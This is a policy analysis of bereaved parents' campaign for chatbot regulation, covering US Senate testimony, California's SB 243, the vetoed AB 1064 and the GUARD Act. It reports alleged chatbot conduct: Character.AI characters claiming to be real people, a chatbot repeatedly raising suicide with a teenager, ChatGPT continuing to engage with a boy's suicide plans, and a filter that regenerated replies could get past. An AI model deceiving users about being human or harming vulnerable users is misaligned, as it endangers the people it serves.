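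Durbin asked the parents about early warning signs. Garcia repeated much of what she had said in interviews and added that she now told every paediatrician and therapist she met about companion chatbots, so that they could ask their patients about them. Doe's experience suggests this was worthwhile. She said that when she told a psychologist about her son's chats, the psychologist replied that a chatbot "isn't real".

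### Doe and the $100

Doe said that Character.AI had tried to force her son into arbitration, in which a private arbitrator settles a dispute instead of a court. She said the company was relying on a contract he had supposedly accepted at 15, which limited its liability to $100.

Hawley asked Doe whether the company had "offered you 100 bucks", and she said that was correct. Durbin and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, both expressed outrage at the figure. But Doe's opening statement had described only a limit on liability, which restricts how much a family can win, and not an offer to settle. Character.AI told Belanger that it had never offered Doe $100 or argued that its liability was limited to that amount.

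The delay is easier to document. In her prepared statement, Doe (2025) wrote that the company had threatened years of appeals if she didn't agree to arbitrate. In written answers after the hearing, Doe (2025) explained that her side had therefore let an arbitrator decide whether the arbitration clause applied to her son. She alleges that Character.AI then paid the arbitrator's fees late and, against the advice of her son's mental health team, made him give a deposition (sworn testimony before trial) while he was in residential treatment. The company's lawyers questioned him for ten minutes at most.

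The arbitrator decided that the clause didn't bind him. Doe had complained that companies typically choose the arbitrator, but this one ruled in her favour. A federal magistrate judge in Texas let the court case resume in October 2025, according to Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025). Getting back to court had taken Doe about ten months.

### Her written answers

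Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat who had not attended, sent the parents further questions. Garcia (2025) answered that companies should test their products for risks to children long before launch and recall any that prove dangerous. She argued that they already had the tools to detect conversations about suicide, because they used similar ones to block copyright violations, and that only a lack of legal pressure kept them from doing so.

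Garcia sharply criticized Character.AI's filter. When it blocked a reply, she wrote, a child could keep asking for another until a harmful one got through. She also acknowledged that cutting off a conversation about suicide could make a person in crisis feel worse. She wanted developers to keep their products out of such conversations in the first place, but that is hard to guarantee when the user can raise the subject.

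She was more flexible on age limits than she had been in front of Britt. She now wrote of age checks and verified parental consent for products that nobody had independently found safe for children, which implies that some minors could use them. But she warned against leaving too much to parents. She wrote that asking them to design the safeguards was like asking parents who had lost children in car accidents how to build a better emergency brake.

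Booker also asked about forced arbitration and about contracts that treat users' chats as the company's "proprietary data". Garcia supported a ban on forced arbitration in chatbot contracts. She noted that most states already let minors out of contracts, but said a ban would spare families having to argue the point. Doe's ten months are an example of how long that argument can take.

Large parts of Garcia's and Doe's answers are word-for-word identical, and the same two lawyers, Meetali Jain and Matthew Bergman, signed both sets. The answers are best read as the position of the families' legal team, with some personal detail from each mother. Raine (2025), in *Questions for the Record*, answered separately that safety and mental health, not profit or engagement, should set the standards for teenagers' chatbots.

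### The companies' replies and Hawley's letters

OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI all told NPR that they were redesigning their chatbots to make them safer. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was building a system to estimate whether a user was under 18, and would treat users as teenagers when it was unsure of their age. The company also promised parental controls by the end of the month. On the morning of the hearing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had published an essay on teenagers' safety, which Hawley held up and dismissed.

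In her written answers, Garcia gave an early assessment of those controls. She cited a *Washington Post* journalist who had got around them within minutes, and whose test account triggered an alert to the "parent" only after about 24 hours. But she credited ChatGPT with directing teenagers to professional help when they brought up self-harm.

OpenAI later responded to the Raines' allegations in court. According to AEI, a Washington research institute, it disputed the cause of Adam's death, pointed to problems he had before he used ChatGPT, and said the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to people or services that could help. Klobuchar had mentioned such referrals at the hearing, drawing on Raine's own written testimony. Raine complained that ChatGPT continued the conversation when Adam ignored the referrals, and the number of referrals doesn't address that complaint.

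Two days after the hearing, Senator Josh Hawley asked Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, the maker of Snapchat, for all their communications about their chatbot policies by 17 October (Senator Josh Hawley's office, 2025, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*). He had begun by investigating only Meta in August, and wrote that he had widened the investigation because of the parents' testimony. He told each company that its products were "responsible" for grave harm to children, though no court had found this.

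The letters could have revealed what the companies knew about the risks, information Garcia had asked Britt for. Hawley also anticipated the confidentiality objection Garcia had met in her lawsuit. A company that considered its documents confidential could negotiate terms with his staff, but he still expected to see them. However, the letters were requests rather than subpoenas, which Blackburn had threatened to use against Meta. Garcia soon returned to Washington to speak in support of the GUARD Act, a Senate bill to bar minors from companion chatbots, as Fox News reported in *Mother says AI chatbot encouraged 14-year-old son to commit suicide*.

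## What was her part in California's chatbot law?

Garcia began promoting SB 243, California's chatbot bill, in April 2025. She testified for it and appeared at press conferences with Steve Padilla, the Democratic state senator from San Diego who wrote the bill. It sets rules for companies that offer companion chatbots in the state. The legislature passed it five days before Garcia testified in Washington, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Garcia welcomed the final law, although several child-safety groups had stopped supporting it by then.

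### Her work with Padilla

Common Sense Media (2025) endorsed the bill at its launch on 3 February. Sewell's death was part of Padilla's argument from the beginning, when the California Globe quoted him on Garcia's lawsuit and the chatbot's request that her son "come home".

On 8 April, before the bill's first committee hearing, Padilla held a press conference in Sacramento. Pluribus News' *Lawmakers address risks of companion chatbots* reported that the Florida teenager's mother, whom it did not name, appeared with him. She may also have testified that day. His office's signing announcement, *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, says she testified at "multiple hearings", but Pluribus News mentions only the press conference. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 12–0.

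Garcia travelled from Florida and testified before the Assembly's privacy committee on 8 July. She also spoke at another press conference that day, where StateScoop's *Citing risk to kids, California bill targets controversial AI 'companion' chatbots* (2025) pictured her on stage with Padilla, two other senators and the head of the Transparency Coalition, an AI policy group. In her testimony, she said that Sewell had told a chatbot he was considering suicide, and that it never referred him to a crisis line or told him it was AI. The Transparency Coalition's *Heartbreaking testimony in California Assembly for AI companion chatbot bill SB 243* (2025) quotes her as saying that with a law like this, "he might still be alive today". The committee approved the bill 11–1.

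*SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff background paper for the hearing, reprinted one of Sewell's conversations about suicide. In it, the Daenerys character tells him not to talk like that and says it won't let him hurt himself, but it stays in the role of a lover afraid of losing him and doesn't suggest any real help. This was Garcia's main complaint.

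Nobody can know whether a crisis protocol would have saved Garcia's son. In his last conversation he wrote of coming home, and a program that scans for explicit statements about suicide could miss that. Adam Raine died even though ChatGPT had repeatedly referred him to crisis services. In an August letter to legislators, the Office of Senator Steve Padilla (2025) quoted OpenAI's admission that such safeguards can become "less reliable in long interactions". Referrals might still help many people, but Garcia was asking the committee to expect a lot from them.

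### What changed before the final vote

The versions of the bill that Garcia supported in April and July were stronger than the law in most respects. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) and the July background paper describe those versions, and the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) is the text of the law.

| Subject | Bill in July 2025 | Law as signed |
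|---|---|---|
| Addictive design | Reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and against encouraging more use | Dropped |
| Notice that the chatbot isn't human | For every user, at the start and every three hours | For users who might otherwise be misled, and for all known minors |
| Crisis protocol | Required | Kept |
| Sexual content | No rule | Limited rule for known minors |
| Outside audits | Regular, with a public summary | Dropped |
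| Annual reports | How often users expressed suicidal thoughts, and how often the chatbot raised suicide | How often the company referred users to crisis services, and what its protocols are |
| Exempt products | Customer service bots | Also some business tools, video game characters and smart speakers |
| Private right of action | Included | Kept |

The clause on rewards came closest to Garcia's argument that the app was addictive. If people can't predict when a pleasing response will come, they tend to keep checking for one, as they do with slot machines. Assembly staff gave the example of a chatbot that sends "I miss you" to someone who has stopped using it.

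The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that this clause violated the First Amendment. The clause would have restricted what chatbots could say to adults as well as children, so the state would have needed a compelling reason and a narrowly written rule. The foundation doubted that chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify the restriction. Padilla said in April that he didn't see a First Amendment problem. By mid-July he had told another Assembly committee that he would keep working on the issue, according to the Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI, online safety bills amid free speech concerns* (2025).

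His letter of 27 August still listed "preventing addictive engagement patterns" among the bill's purposes. The 4 September version dropped that clause and the audits, and widened the exemptions. In *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, Lima-Strong (2025) cited two unnamed people who said that the governor's office had been consulted on the changes. Padilla confirmed that he was working closely with that office and argued that there would be no protections at all without the governor's signature. He had reason to be careful, since Newsom had vetoed the state's most sweeping AI safety bill the year before.

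TechNet, a trade group whose members include Meta and OpenAI, had also pressed for changes, leading a coalition with the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). The coalition mainly objected that the definition of a companion chatbot covered general-purpose programs such as ChatGPT. It asked, for example, whether a practice job interview would count as meeting a user's "social needs". Assembly staff replied that the phrase referred to belonging, which people usually find in friends, partners and family, so an interview normally wouldn't count. But the staff wanted ChatGPT to remain covered, because some people had formed intense attachments to it. Padilla made the same argument in August, citing Adam Raine's story, and the definition still covers general-purpose chatbots.

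The coalition had more success opposing the audits, which it said would be expensive and do little for users. Staff had answered that audits would stop companies from "grading their own homework", but the final law relies on the companies' own reports.

TechNet also called the private right of action "overly punitive". It warned that users could sue over a technical fault that delayed a reminder, and wanted the state attorney general to enforce the law instead. Padilla acknowledged that California's courts were badly overstretched but insisted that people needed a remedy for this harm. The private right of action stayed in the law despite the trade groups' objections.

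The September changes split the bill's supporters. Tech Oversight California withdrew its support on 7 September. In the letter, *SB 243 Remove Support*, its director, Haworth (2025), objected to weaker protections, the new exemptions, the loss of audits and the delay in reporting. Common Sense Media, the state branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics and Mothers Against Media Addiction also withdrew their support. The paediatricians feared that parents would think their children were safe when they weren't. Haworth called the bill "worse than doing nothing", a comment that KFI AM 640 repeated in *Advocates Criticize Changes to AI Chatbot Safety Bill* (2025).

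The industry group CCIA first opposed the bill but later said it would make children safer without "creating an overbroad ban on AI products", CalMatters (2025) reported. TechNet still had concerns, and the American Innovators Network, a coalition of AI start-ups, asked Newsom to veto the bill.

The bill still passed easily. The Senate had approved an earlier version 28–5 on 3 June. The Assembly passed the amended bill 59–1 on 10 September, and the Senate accepted the changes 33–3 the next day. Before that vote, Senate staff had told members in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025) that the amendments "significantly narrow" the requirements.

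### What the law requires

SB 243 applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to users in California. A chatbot counts as a companion if it gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. This depends more on what the chatbot can do than on how the company advertises it. *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*, a commentary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, warned that a business assistant could therefore qualify if customers can also use it for companionship.

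The exemptions are narrower than Haworth's letter suggests. A video game character is exempt only if it sticks to the game and can't discuss mental health, self-harm or explicit sex. A smart speaker loses its exemption if it sustains a relationship with the user or tends to produce emotional responses.

**Disclosure and reminders.** A company must clearly tell users that a chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, and it must always tell users it knows are minors. During a continuing conversation, it must also remind these minors at least every three hours to take a break and that they are talking to a machine. Legislative staff cited average use of about two hours a day on Character.AI, so many children would never see a reminder. Disclosure might not have changed much for Sewell, since he had told his mother that he was talking to "just an AI bot".

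The **crisis protocol** requirement protects adults as well as minors. A company can't offer its chatbot unless it maintains a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the company must refer that person to a service such as a crisis line. It must also publish details of the protocol online. Companies otherwise have a lot of freedom. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had complained that companies couldn't tell what would count as a sufficient protocol, and the final text doesn't define one.

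Garcia overstated the law's effect in the signing announcement when she said that companion chatbots in California would no longer be able to discuss suicide with children or vulnerable people. The law requires companies to have a protocol for preventing harmful content, but it doesn't guarantee that the protocol will always work. Her description could give parents the false confidence that the paediatricians had worried about.

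**Sexual content.** When a company knows a user is a minor, it must take "reasonable measures" to stop its chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the child to engage in sexually explicit conduct. Most sexual role-play in text does neither, so the rule would probably have missed many messages of the kind that Garcia described to the US Senate as sexual abuse.

**Warnings and reports.** Companies must tell all users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. From 1 July 2027 they must also report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish data from the reports. They must measure suicidal thoughts using "evidence-based methods", which the law firm ZwillGen takes to mean that a simple keyword search won't be enough.

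The new reports will be less informative than those the earlier bill would have required. A large number of referrals could mean that many users are in distress, or only that the company's detection system is very sensitive. The earlier bill would also have made companies count how often a chatbot itself brought up suicide. Garcia had alleged that Sewell's chatbot did so repeatedly, and the count could have shown how common the problem was.

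SB 243 lets anyone who suffers an actual injury because a company broke the law sue for a court order, legal fees, and damages equal to their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Requiring an injury should rule out many of the trivial cases that TechNet feared. The law also leaves companies' duties under other laws in place, so a family can still bring a product liability claim like Garcia's. That weakens Haworth's claim that the bill was worse than nothing.

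### When does a company "know"?

SB 243's duties to minors depend on whether a company "knows" that a user is a minor, but the law doesn't define "knows". A company clearly knows a user's age if the user gives it truthfully when signing up. But a child can enter a false birth date, and the law doesn't require age verification. It is also unclear whether a company "knows" what a child has told only its chatbot. Garcia alleges that Sewell mentioned his age in his chats, so the question would have mattered in his case.

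Haworth read the provision as requiring "actual knowledge", which she said companies could easily ignore. Her concern is reasonable, because a company that avoids finding out its users' ages also avoids several duties. But the trade groups had a practical argument too, telling the Assembly in July that a company can't treat minors differently unless it knows who they are, and that checking everyone's age is expensive and invades users' privacy. Staff dismissed the point because the bill at the time gave every user the same notices. The September amendments replaced many of those notices with duties to known minors, which made knowing users' ages much more important.

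The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) listed AB 1043, a law on age signals for apps and online services, in the same legislative package as SB 243. These signals could give chatbot companies information about users' ages that SB 243 doesn't require them to seek.

### How much influence did she have?

The main evidence of Garcia's influence comes from Padilla. In his August letter, he called her "a fierce advocate for chatbot safeguards" and said he was honoured to have had her beside him twice that year. But a politician has good reason to praise a bereaved parent who supports his bill, and Padilla didn't say that she had written or changed any part of it.

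The committee papers are better evidence that her lawsuit mattered. Staff retold Sewell's story in their analyses from April to September, often quoting his messages from the New York Times article published when she sued. They also described the Texas boy whose mother later testified as Jane Doe, and a Belgian man who had died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot. Of these cases, Padilla cited Sewell's in his own statement of why the bill was necessary. Garcia had made that possible by suing and speaking publicly, months before her first known appearance with him.

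Her effect on the details is harder to show. The crisis protocol directly addresses her complaint about Sewell's chatbot, but New York lawmakers had announced a bill with a similar idea in January 2025. New York's governor signed a law requiring such protocols in May, five months before California's, so Padilla's description of SB 243 as the first of its kind needs qualification. Those lawmakers may have known about Sewell, whose death was already national news.

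Her influence is also hard to judge from the votes. The bill passed its first committee 12–0 and had only one opponent on the Assembly floor, so it probably didn't need her testimony to pass. By late August, Padilla was also relying on the death of Adam Raine, which involved a Californian family and a much more widely used chatbot. Padilla gave up the audits and the clause on addictive design even though she had argued for a stronger bill.

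### The stricter bill that Newsom vetoed

Many of the groups that left SB 243 were already supporting AB 1064, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan that would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behaviour. The California Legislature's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) lists six types, including encouraging self-harm, having sexually explicit conversations, providing therapy without professional supervision, and putting agreement with a child ahead of the facts or the child's safety.

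AB 1064 also had a stronger rule on age. At first, it would have covered only users a company actually knew were children. From 2027, a company would have had to treat every user as a child unless it had reasonably determined otherwise.

CCIA and its allies argued that no general-purpose chatbot could meet the bill's standard. They said that ordinary advice about healthy eating might encourage an eating disorder that the user had never mentioned. They warned that companies would respond by banning all minors, and students would lose useful tools. Newsom vetoed the bill on the day he signed SB 243, writing that its restrictions were so broad that they "may unintentionally lead to a total ban".

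Language models produce unpredictable replies, so a company would struggle to show that a harmful one wasn't foreseeable. But the bill covered only chatbots that remembered personal information, asked unprompted emotional questions and kept up a dialogue about the user's personal life. A company could have complied by banning teenagers from its chatbots entirely, or by offering them a homework assistant without those features.

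TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, another industry group, each reported spending nearly $200,000 on lobbying the legislature in the first half of 2025, compared with about $94,000 for Common Sense Media. Those totals include lobbying on bills other than these two. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* that Bauer-Kahan was "sorely disappointed" by the veto, while TechNet thanked the governor.

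Garcia's position on AB 1064 is unclear. A week before the veto, the Raines and 153 other bereaved parents asked Newsom to sign it, but Common Sense Media's *Families Devastated by Tragedy Urge Governor Newsom to Sign Kids' Online Safety Legislation* (2025) names only the Raines among them. Her lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project were part of the coalition behind the bill, according to Common Sense Media's *Kids' Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064*. That September, she asked the US Senate to keep everyone under 18 off chatbots, a request much closer to AB 1064 than to SB 243.

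Her support for SB 243 doesn't mean she opposed the stricter bill, since Padilla and Bauer-Kahan had backed each other's proposals and hoped Newsom would sign both. In his veto message, Newsom promised to work on another bill the following year. In 2026 the two lawmakers jointly sponsored SB 1119, which would amend SB 243's main duties, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026).

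## What do the parents demand, and what are the objections?

SB 243 gave Garcia only part of what she had asked for. The parents who testified beside her in Washington share most of her demands. Several of those demands appear in the GUARD Act, which Senator Hawley rewrote in 2026 and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved unanimously that April. His new text, the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), is detailed enough to show how those demands would work in practice.

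### An age limit that companies must check

Garcia asked the Senate to keep everyone under 18 off chatbots in their current form. The GUARD Act is narrower and bans minors only from companion chatbots, which it defines as those that simulate a lasting relationship or an emotional exchange. They must also show the user affection, respond to the user's emotional disclosures, or maintain a character that presents itself as a sentient being, a fictional person or a "social entity".

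On the day the law took effect, companies would have to freeze every existing companion account until its owner proved they were an adult. New users would have to prove their age when they signed up, and companies would repeat the check from time to time. A typed birth date wouldn't be enough. Companies could check a government ID, rely on age information that a bank, app store or phone system had taken from one, or use any other "commercially reasonable" method. Each violation could cost up to $250,000.

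A company has to check adults' ages too in order to identify children. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), the critics' fullest case, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, points out that some adults have no government ID and others don't want to give up their anonymity. Hackers have also repeatedly breached age verification systems, according to the Washington Examiner's *False GUARD*. A leak would be especially painful for chatbot users because it could reveal who uses an app for romance or emotional support.

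Hawley's bill addresses some of these concerns. Companies could collect only the data they needed for the age check, would have to encrypt it and delete it when it was no longer necessary, and couldn't sell or share it. These limits would reduce the damage from a leak, but they can't rule one out. The trade group NetChoice (2026) also warned of "constant reverification of identity", and The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reported that users would have to prove their age every time they talked to a companion, but the rewritten bill says "periodically".

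Estimating age is less intrusive than checking documents. ChatGPT now estimates age from signals such as the times of day when someone is active, and an adult it mistakes for a teenager can correct the error with a selfie. ITIF cites a success rate of 99.3 per cent for 13- to 17-year-olds at Yoti, a company that estimates age from faces. That rate is impressive, but it doesn't measure how many young adults the software would wrongly turn away.

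The free-speech objection would remain even if the age checks worked perfectly. Writing for the free-speech group FIRE, Coleman (2026) argued in *Senate's Rush to Regulate AI Chatbots Is Bad for Everybody* that the First Amendment requires lawmakers to target illegal conduct without burdening the exchange of ideas. The R Street Institute's *The GUARD Act Undermines the First Amendment and Parental Choice* also calls the bill unconstitutional. Most conversations with a companion chatbot are legal, and the bill would bar every minor, and any adult who refused the check, from having them.

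Supporters can reply that a chatbot's output may not be protected speech at all. The America First Policy Institute's *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (2026) cites a Supreme Court opinion in which Justice Elena Kagan declined to address feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online". A chatbot also responds to its user, although its developer's training shapes the replies. Judge Conway left the issue open in May 2025, and courts could rule either way.

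A ban on sexual role-play with minors is easier to defend legally than a ban on companionship. The Supreme Court has allowed age checks for pornography, and Public Knowledge, a digital rights group, accepts in *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* that they could probably apply to erotic chatbots as well. The group opposes broader limits because they would keep young people from educational and creative uses.

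#### Ordinary tools and blocked teenagers

The 2025 version of the GUARD Act defined companions so loosely that the Electronic Frontier Foundation thought it could cover homework help. The rewritten bill exempts chatbots that can handle only a narrow purpose, such as a shop's returns assistant, but it is still unclear whether it covers general assistants. A student who tells ChatGPT about exam nerves is making an emotional disclosure, and a sympathetic answer might be enough to bring the program under the ban. But a definition that left out general assistants would not have covered Adam Raine's case, which also started with homework help.

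After the rewrite, EFF acknowledged that Congress had improved the bill but said that small developers might still block minors completely to avoid the penalties. Under the bill, a company only has to run a reasonable age check and act on the result, so an honest mistake about one user's age shouldn't bring a fine. But nobody knows yet what a court would consider reasonable, and a small company can't easily afford a court case to find out.

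Losing access to chatbots could hurt isolated teenagers most. ITIF notes that chatbots are available at night, when friends and relatives may not be, and that much of rural America is short of mental health professionals. It cites an estimate that one in eight adolescents asks chatbots for mental health advice. Some teenagers want to ask about their sexuality or health but don't feel safe doing so at home.

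Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association gave the other side at the Senate hearing. He said teenagers learn empathy and compromise through small conflicts with other people, and a chatbot that agrees with almost everything gives them no practice. Both concerns are reasonable, and they probably apply to different children. An age limit applies equally to a teenager with nobody to talk to, who may benefit from a chatbot, and a teenager with friends, who would lose out by withdrawing into one.

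ITIF's *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) objects that the bill doesn't let parents make an exception. Garcia supports the bill, although her written answers to the Senate had allowed for verified parental consent. The think tank would prefer a "child flag", a setting that a parent switches on once for each device. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block the child from that content. Adults wouldn't have to show ID, but the system would protect children only on devices where a parent had switched on the flag.

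### Testing before release

Jane Doe, the Texas mother who testified with Garcia, wants independent experts to certify chatbots before children can use them. Garcia wants developers to show before launch that a product won't contribute to death or violence, or do lasting harm to a child's development. Raine (2025), in *Written Testimony*, accused OpenAI of squeezing months of safety tests for GPT-4o into one week to beat Google to market. He based this on press reports.

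Common Sense Media's work suggests what such tests could involve. Its staff and Stanford researchers opened accounts as 14-year-olds, brought up subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and sex, and recorded how the chatbots replied. Torney (2025) reports in *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney* that only about one in five Meta AI conversations that clearly mentioned suicide or self-harm led to suitable help. A certifier could run similar conversations and set a pass mark.

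No test can prove that a chatbot is safe in every conversation, because users can say anything and the same message can produce different replies. Garcia's standard comes close to requiring such proof, and Raine's demand that OpenAI "guarantee" ChatGPT's safety does require it. Companies also replace their models often. The Washington Examiner argues that lawmakers tend to react to harm from old models while newer ones get better at handling conversations with minors.

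But a test can be useful without proving that nothing can go wrong. Crash tests make cars safer without guaranteeing that anyone will survive a crash. A Utah law that ITIF praises compares the risks of mental health chatbots with those of seeing a licensed therapist. It's harder to find a fair comparison for a chatbot that plays a girlfriend, so lawmakers would have to decide how much risk to accept.

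The length of the test also matters. Torney told the Senate that safety features weaken in long conversations, because the growing history pushes the safety instructions out of the limited amount of text the model can take into account. A tester who sends 20 messages could miss this, whereas Sewell used Character.AI for ten months.

Companies' terms of service also leave independent testers unsure what they can lawfully do, according to Torney's written answers after the hearing, *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney, Common Sense Media* (2025). If Congress wants tests that companies don't control, it will probably have to protect the people who run them.

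### Crisis protocols and alerts to parents

A crisis protocol starts with software that looks for signs of suicidal thinking in a user's messages. If it finds any, the chatbot can show a helpline number or stop discussing the subject, and staff can review the conversation or contact someone who can help. In her written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Garcia asked companies to involve emergency services when a user is in crisis. The company would also have to tell parents immediately if they had linked their account to their child's. Raine wants chatbots to refuse any conversation about self-harm with a minor.

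Adam's case shows that a referral alone may achieve little. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times. NPR took Raine's testimony to mean that it never did, but his written testimony describes "cursory hotline resources" that appeared while the chatbot continued to engage with Adam's plans. In later answers, Raine added that many conversations contained no referral and that the warnings eventually stopped.

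By the family's count, ChatGPT also mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's figure, since some of those mentions may have been referrals, and it doesn't show how many were harmful. But if both counts are right, the subject kept coming up after ChatGPT first referred Adam to help.

A helpline number leaves the next step to the person in crisis. Adam was 16, and the program that gave him the number also called itself "still your friend". Raine believes that OpenAI's systems flagged his son's messages, yet nobody contacted the family. Torney pointed out that Adam had a paid account, so the company could have used his billing details to reach them. An alert to his parents would at least have involved someone who could act.

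Alerts also carry risks. A teenager might be joking or writing a story, and a false alarm could bring the police to the house. Other teenagers might stop confiding in anyone if they knew their parents could find out, and some are in danger from their parents. With so many users, errors are hard to avoid. Raine quoted an estimate by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that 1,500 people a week might talk to ChatGPT about suicide before killing themselves. Finding them among hundreds of millions of users would mean flagging many people who were in no danger.

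OpenAI has nevertheless accepted the principle. On the day of the hearing, IAPP reported, OpenAI promised to contact parents or the authorities if a user under 18 showed suicidal thoughts, and Altman wrote that safety came before privacy for teenagers. Trained staff could check an alert before anyone called a parent, which would catch some mistakes but take time. ITIF also supports crisis protocols, and suggests requiring companion chatbots in roles like teacher or therapist to report abuse, as people in those jobs must. That could help a child who isn't safe at home.

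Raine's complete ban on the subject is harder to defend. A chatbot that stops replying could leave a frightened child alone, a danger Garcia acknowledged. It would be safer for the chatbot to refuse to give any encouragement or information about methods while helping the child reach a person.

### Telling users that the chatbot isn't human

Under the GUARD Act, every chatbot would have to state at the start of each conversation that it is an AI system and that it doesn't provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services. It would have to repeat the statement about services at regular intervals. It couldn't claim to be human when a user asked, or present itself, "directly or indirectly", as a licensed professional. The bill names therapists, which would help close the gap that Prinstein described in state laws on professional titles.

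ITIF expects users to ignore these notices, much as they click through cookie banners, and its point is supported by the fact that Sewell became attached to a chatbot he knew was an AI. The bill's rule against claiming to be human could do more than the notices, because Character.AI already had a disclaimer on the screen while its characters insisted that they were real people.

NetChoice called the limits on professional advice a "censorious speech ban". That seems too strong for the rewritten bill. A chatbot could still explain what a medicine does or how a lease works, as long as it didn't pose as a doctor or lawyer. The bill may become outdated, though. ITIF expects some chatbots to match licensed professionals one day and thinks they should then have to meet the same standards as people, but no higher ones.

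### A day in court

Garcia and Doe want families to be able to sue, and Hawley told the hearing that companies wouldn't change until they had to face a jury. He and Senator Durbin have proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would create a federal product liability claim for harm caused by AI. According to Public Knowledge, a developer would have to prove that it had chosen a reasonable alternative design or that none existed. It would also have to warn of foreseeable risks, which the law would presume weren't obvious to a minor. Companies that use someone else's model would be liable only if they misused it or made major changes without the developer's permission.

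Public Knowledge thinks this puts too much of the burden on developers. Some release open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, and have little control over what others do with them. OpenAI can pay for a lawsuit that would ruin a small team. The group also doubts a new law is necessary, since existing product liability law may already cover these cases.

Open-source models do pose a problem, but it doesn't affect Garcia's main complaint, because Character Technologies built its own model and ran the app. Lawmakers could place more responsibility on the company that offers a chatbot to the public, as Public Knowledge prefers, and still give families like hers a claim. Existing law may also be enough, but Garcia had only one trial judge's preliminary ruling to support that, and a statute would spare the next family from having to argue the point again.

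The GUARD Act leaves enforcement to the federal government and state attorneys general, so parents who want to bring their own lawsuits would need another law.

They would also need a way around forced arbitration. Doe acknowledged in her written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee that arbitration can be faster than a lawsuit and cost less in legal fees. But the hearings and evidence are usually secret, and the family can't appeal. Secrecy matters especially to this campaign because much of what the public knows about Sewell's chats comes from court papers. A ban on forced arbitration would stop companies from imposing it on children through their terms of service, but families could still choose arbitration after a dispute began.

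### Chat records and children's data

Garcia wants parents to have access to their children's data and to be told if a conversation suggests danger. She also wants limits on what companies keep, and wrote that a chatbot shouldn't store information about a user's mental health. She criticised ChatGPT's teen accounts because they remembered personal details and let chats be used for training unless someone changed the settings. Prinstein asked for strong privacy protection by default and a ban on selling minors' data.

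Some of these demands conflict. If a company keeps no information about mental health, it can't notice that a child has been getting worse for weeks. It also can't give parents a full record afterwards, and Garcia can ask for Sewell's last messages only because Character.AI kept them. One solution would be to let companies store chats for safety and for the family but forbid them to use the chats for training, advertising or personalizing replies. Garcia's answers don't go into that much detail.

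Teenagers have a claim to privacy too. ITIF objects to the CHATBOT Act, a rival Senate bill by Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, partly because it would have companies collect logs of children's conversations. A violent parent could use the logs to find out that a child had asked for help. A 17-year-old in a loving family may also need to ask questions in private.

An alert about serious danger is easier to justify than unlimited access to a living child's chats because it would reveal much less. The privacy argument against access is weaker after a child has died and the parents are trying to learn why.

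### Keeping state laws

At the hearing, Garcia, Raine and Torney all opposed federal preemption, which would stop states from making their own rules. The GUARD Act sets a minimum that states may exceed, preserving any state law that is "at least as protective" of chatbot users.

The main objection is that companies would have to follow too many different state rules. ITIF counted nearly 100 state chatbot bills by August 2026. A small company with customers across the country might need different notices, reports and age checks for each state, which a large company could manage more easily. Senator Klobuchar answered at the hearing that barring state rules while federal bills kept stalling would leave basically nothing in place.

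The GUARD Act's wording could cause trouble because a court might have to decide whether to compare the act with California's SB 243 as a whole or one rule at a time. SB 243 is weaker than a ban because it lets minors use companion chatbots, but it also lets injured users sue, which the GUARD Act doesn't.

### Where the parents differ

Garcia would start by keeping children away from chatbots, while Raine would start by changing the chatbots themselves. Raine doesn't oppose age limits, and in the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing record he asks why young people need AI companionship at all. But he also worries about adults, whom neither age limits nor parental controls would protect.

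The GUARD Act does little about his concern. Adults would see the bill's notices about AI and professional advice, but its offence of encouraging suicide covers only minors. Public Knowledge, which opposes the bill, similarly says companies could "operate freely" as long as they kept children out. It argues that the law should push them to make their products safer for everyone.

Raine's approach is harder to justify for adults, who have a stronger right to decide what they talk about. A novelist may need to write about suicide, and someone with a terminal illness may want to discuss assisted dying. Almost everyone would agree that a chatbot shouldn't encourage a person in crisis to die, but people would agree much less about the rest of the morality Raine wants built in.

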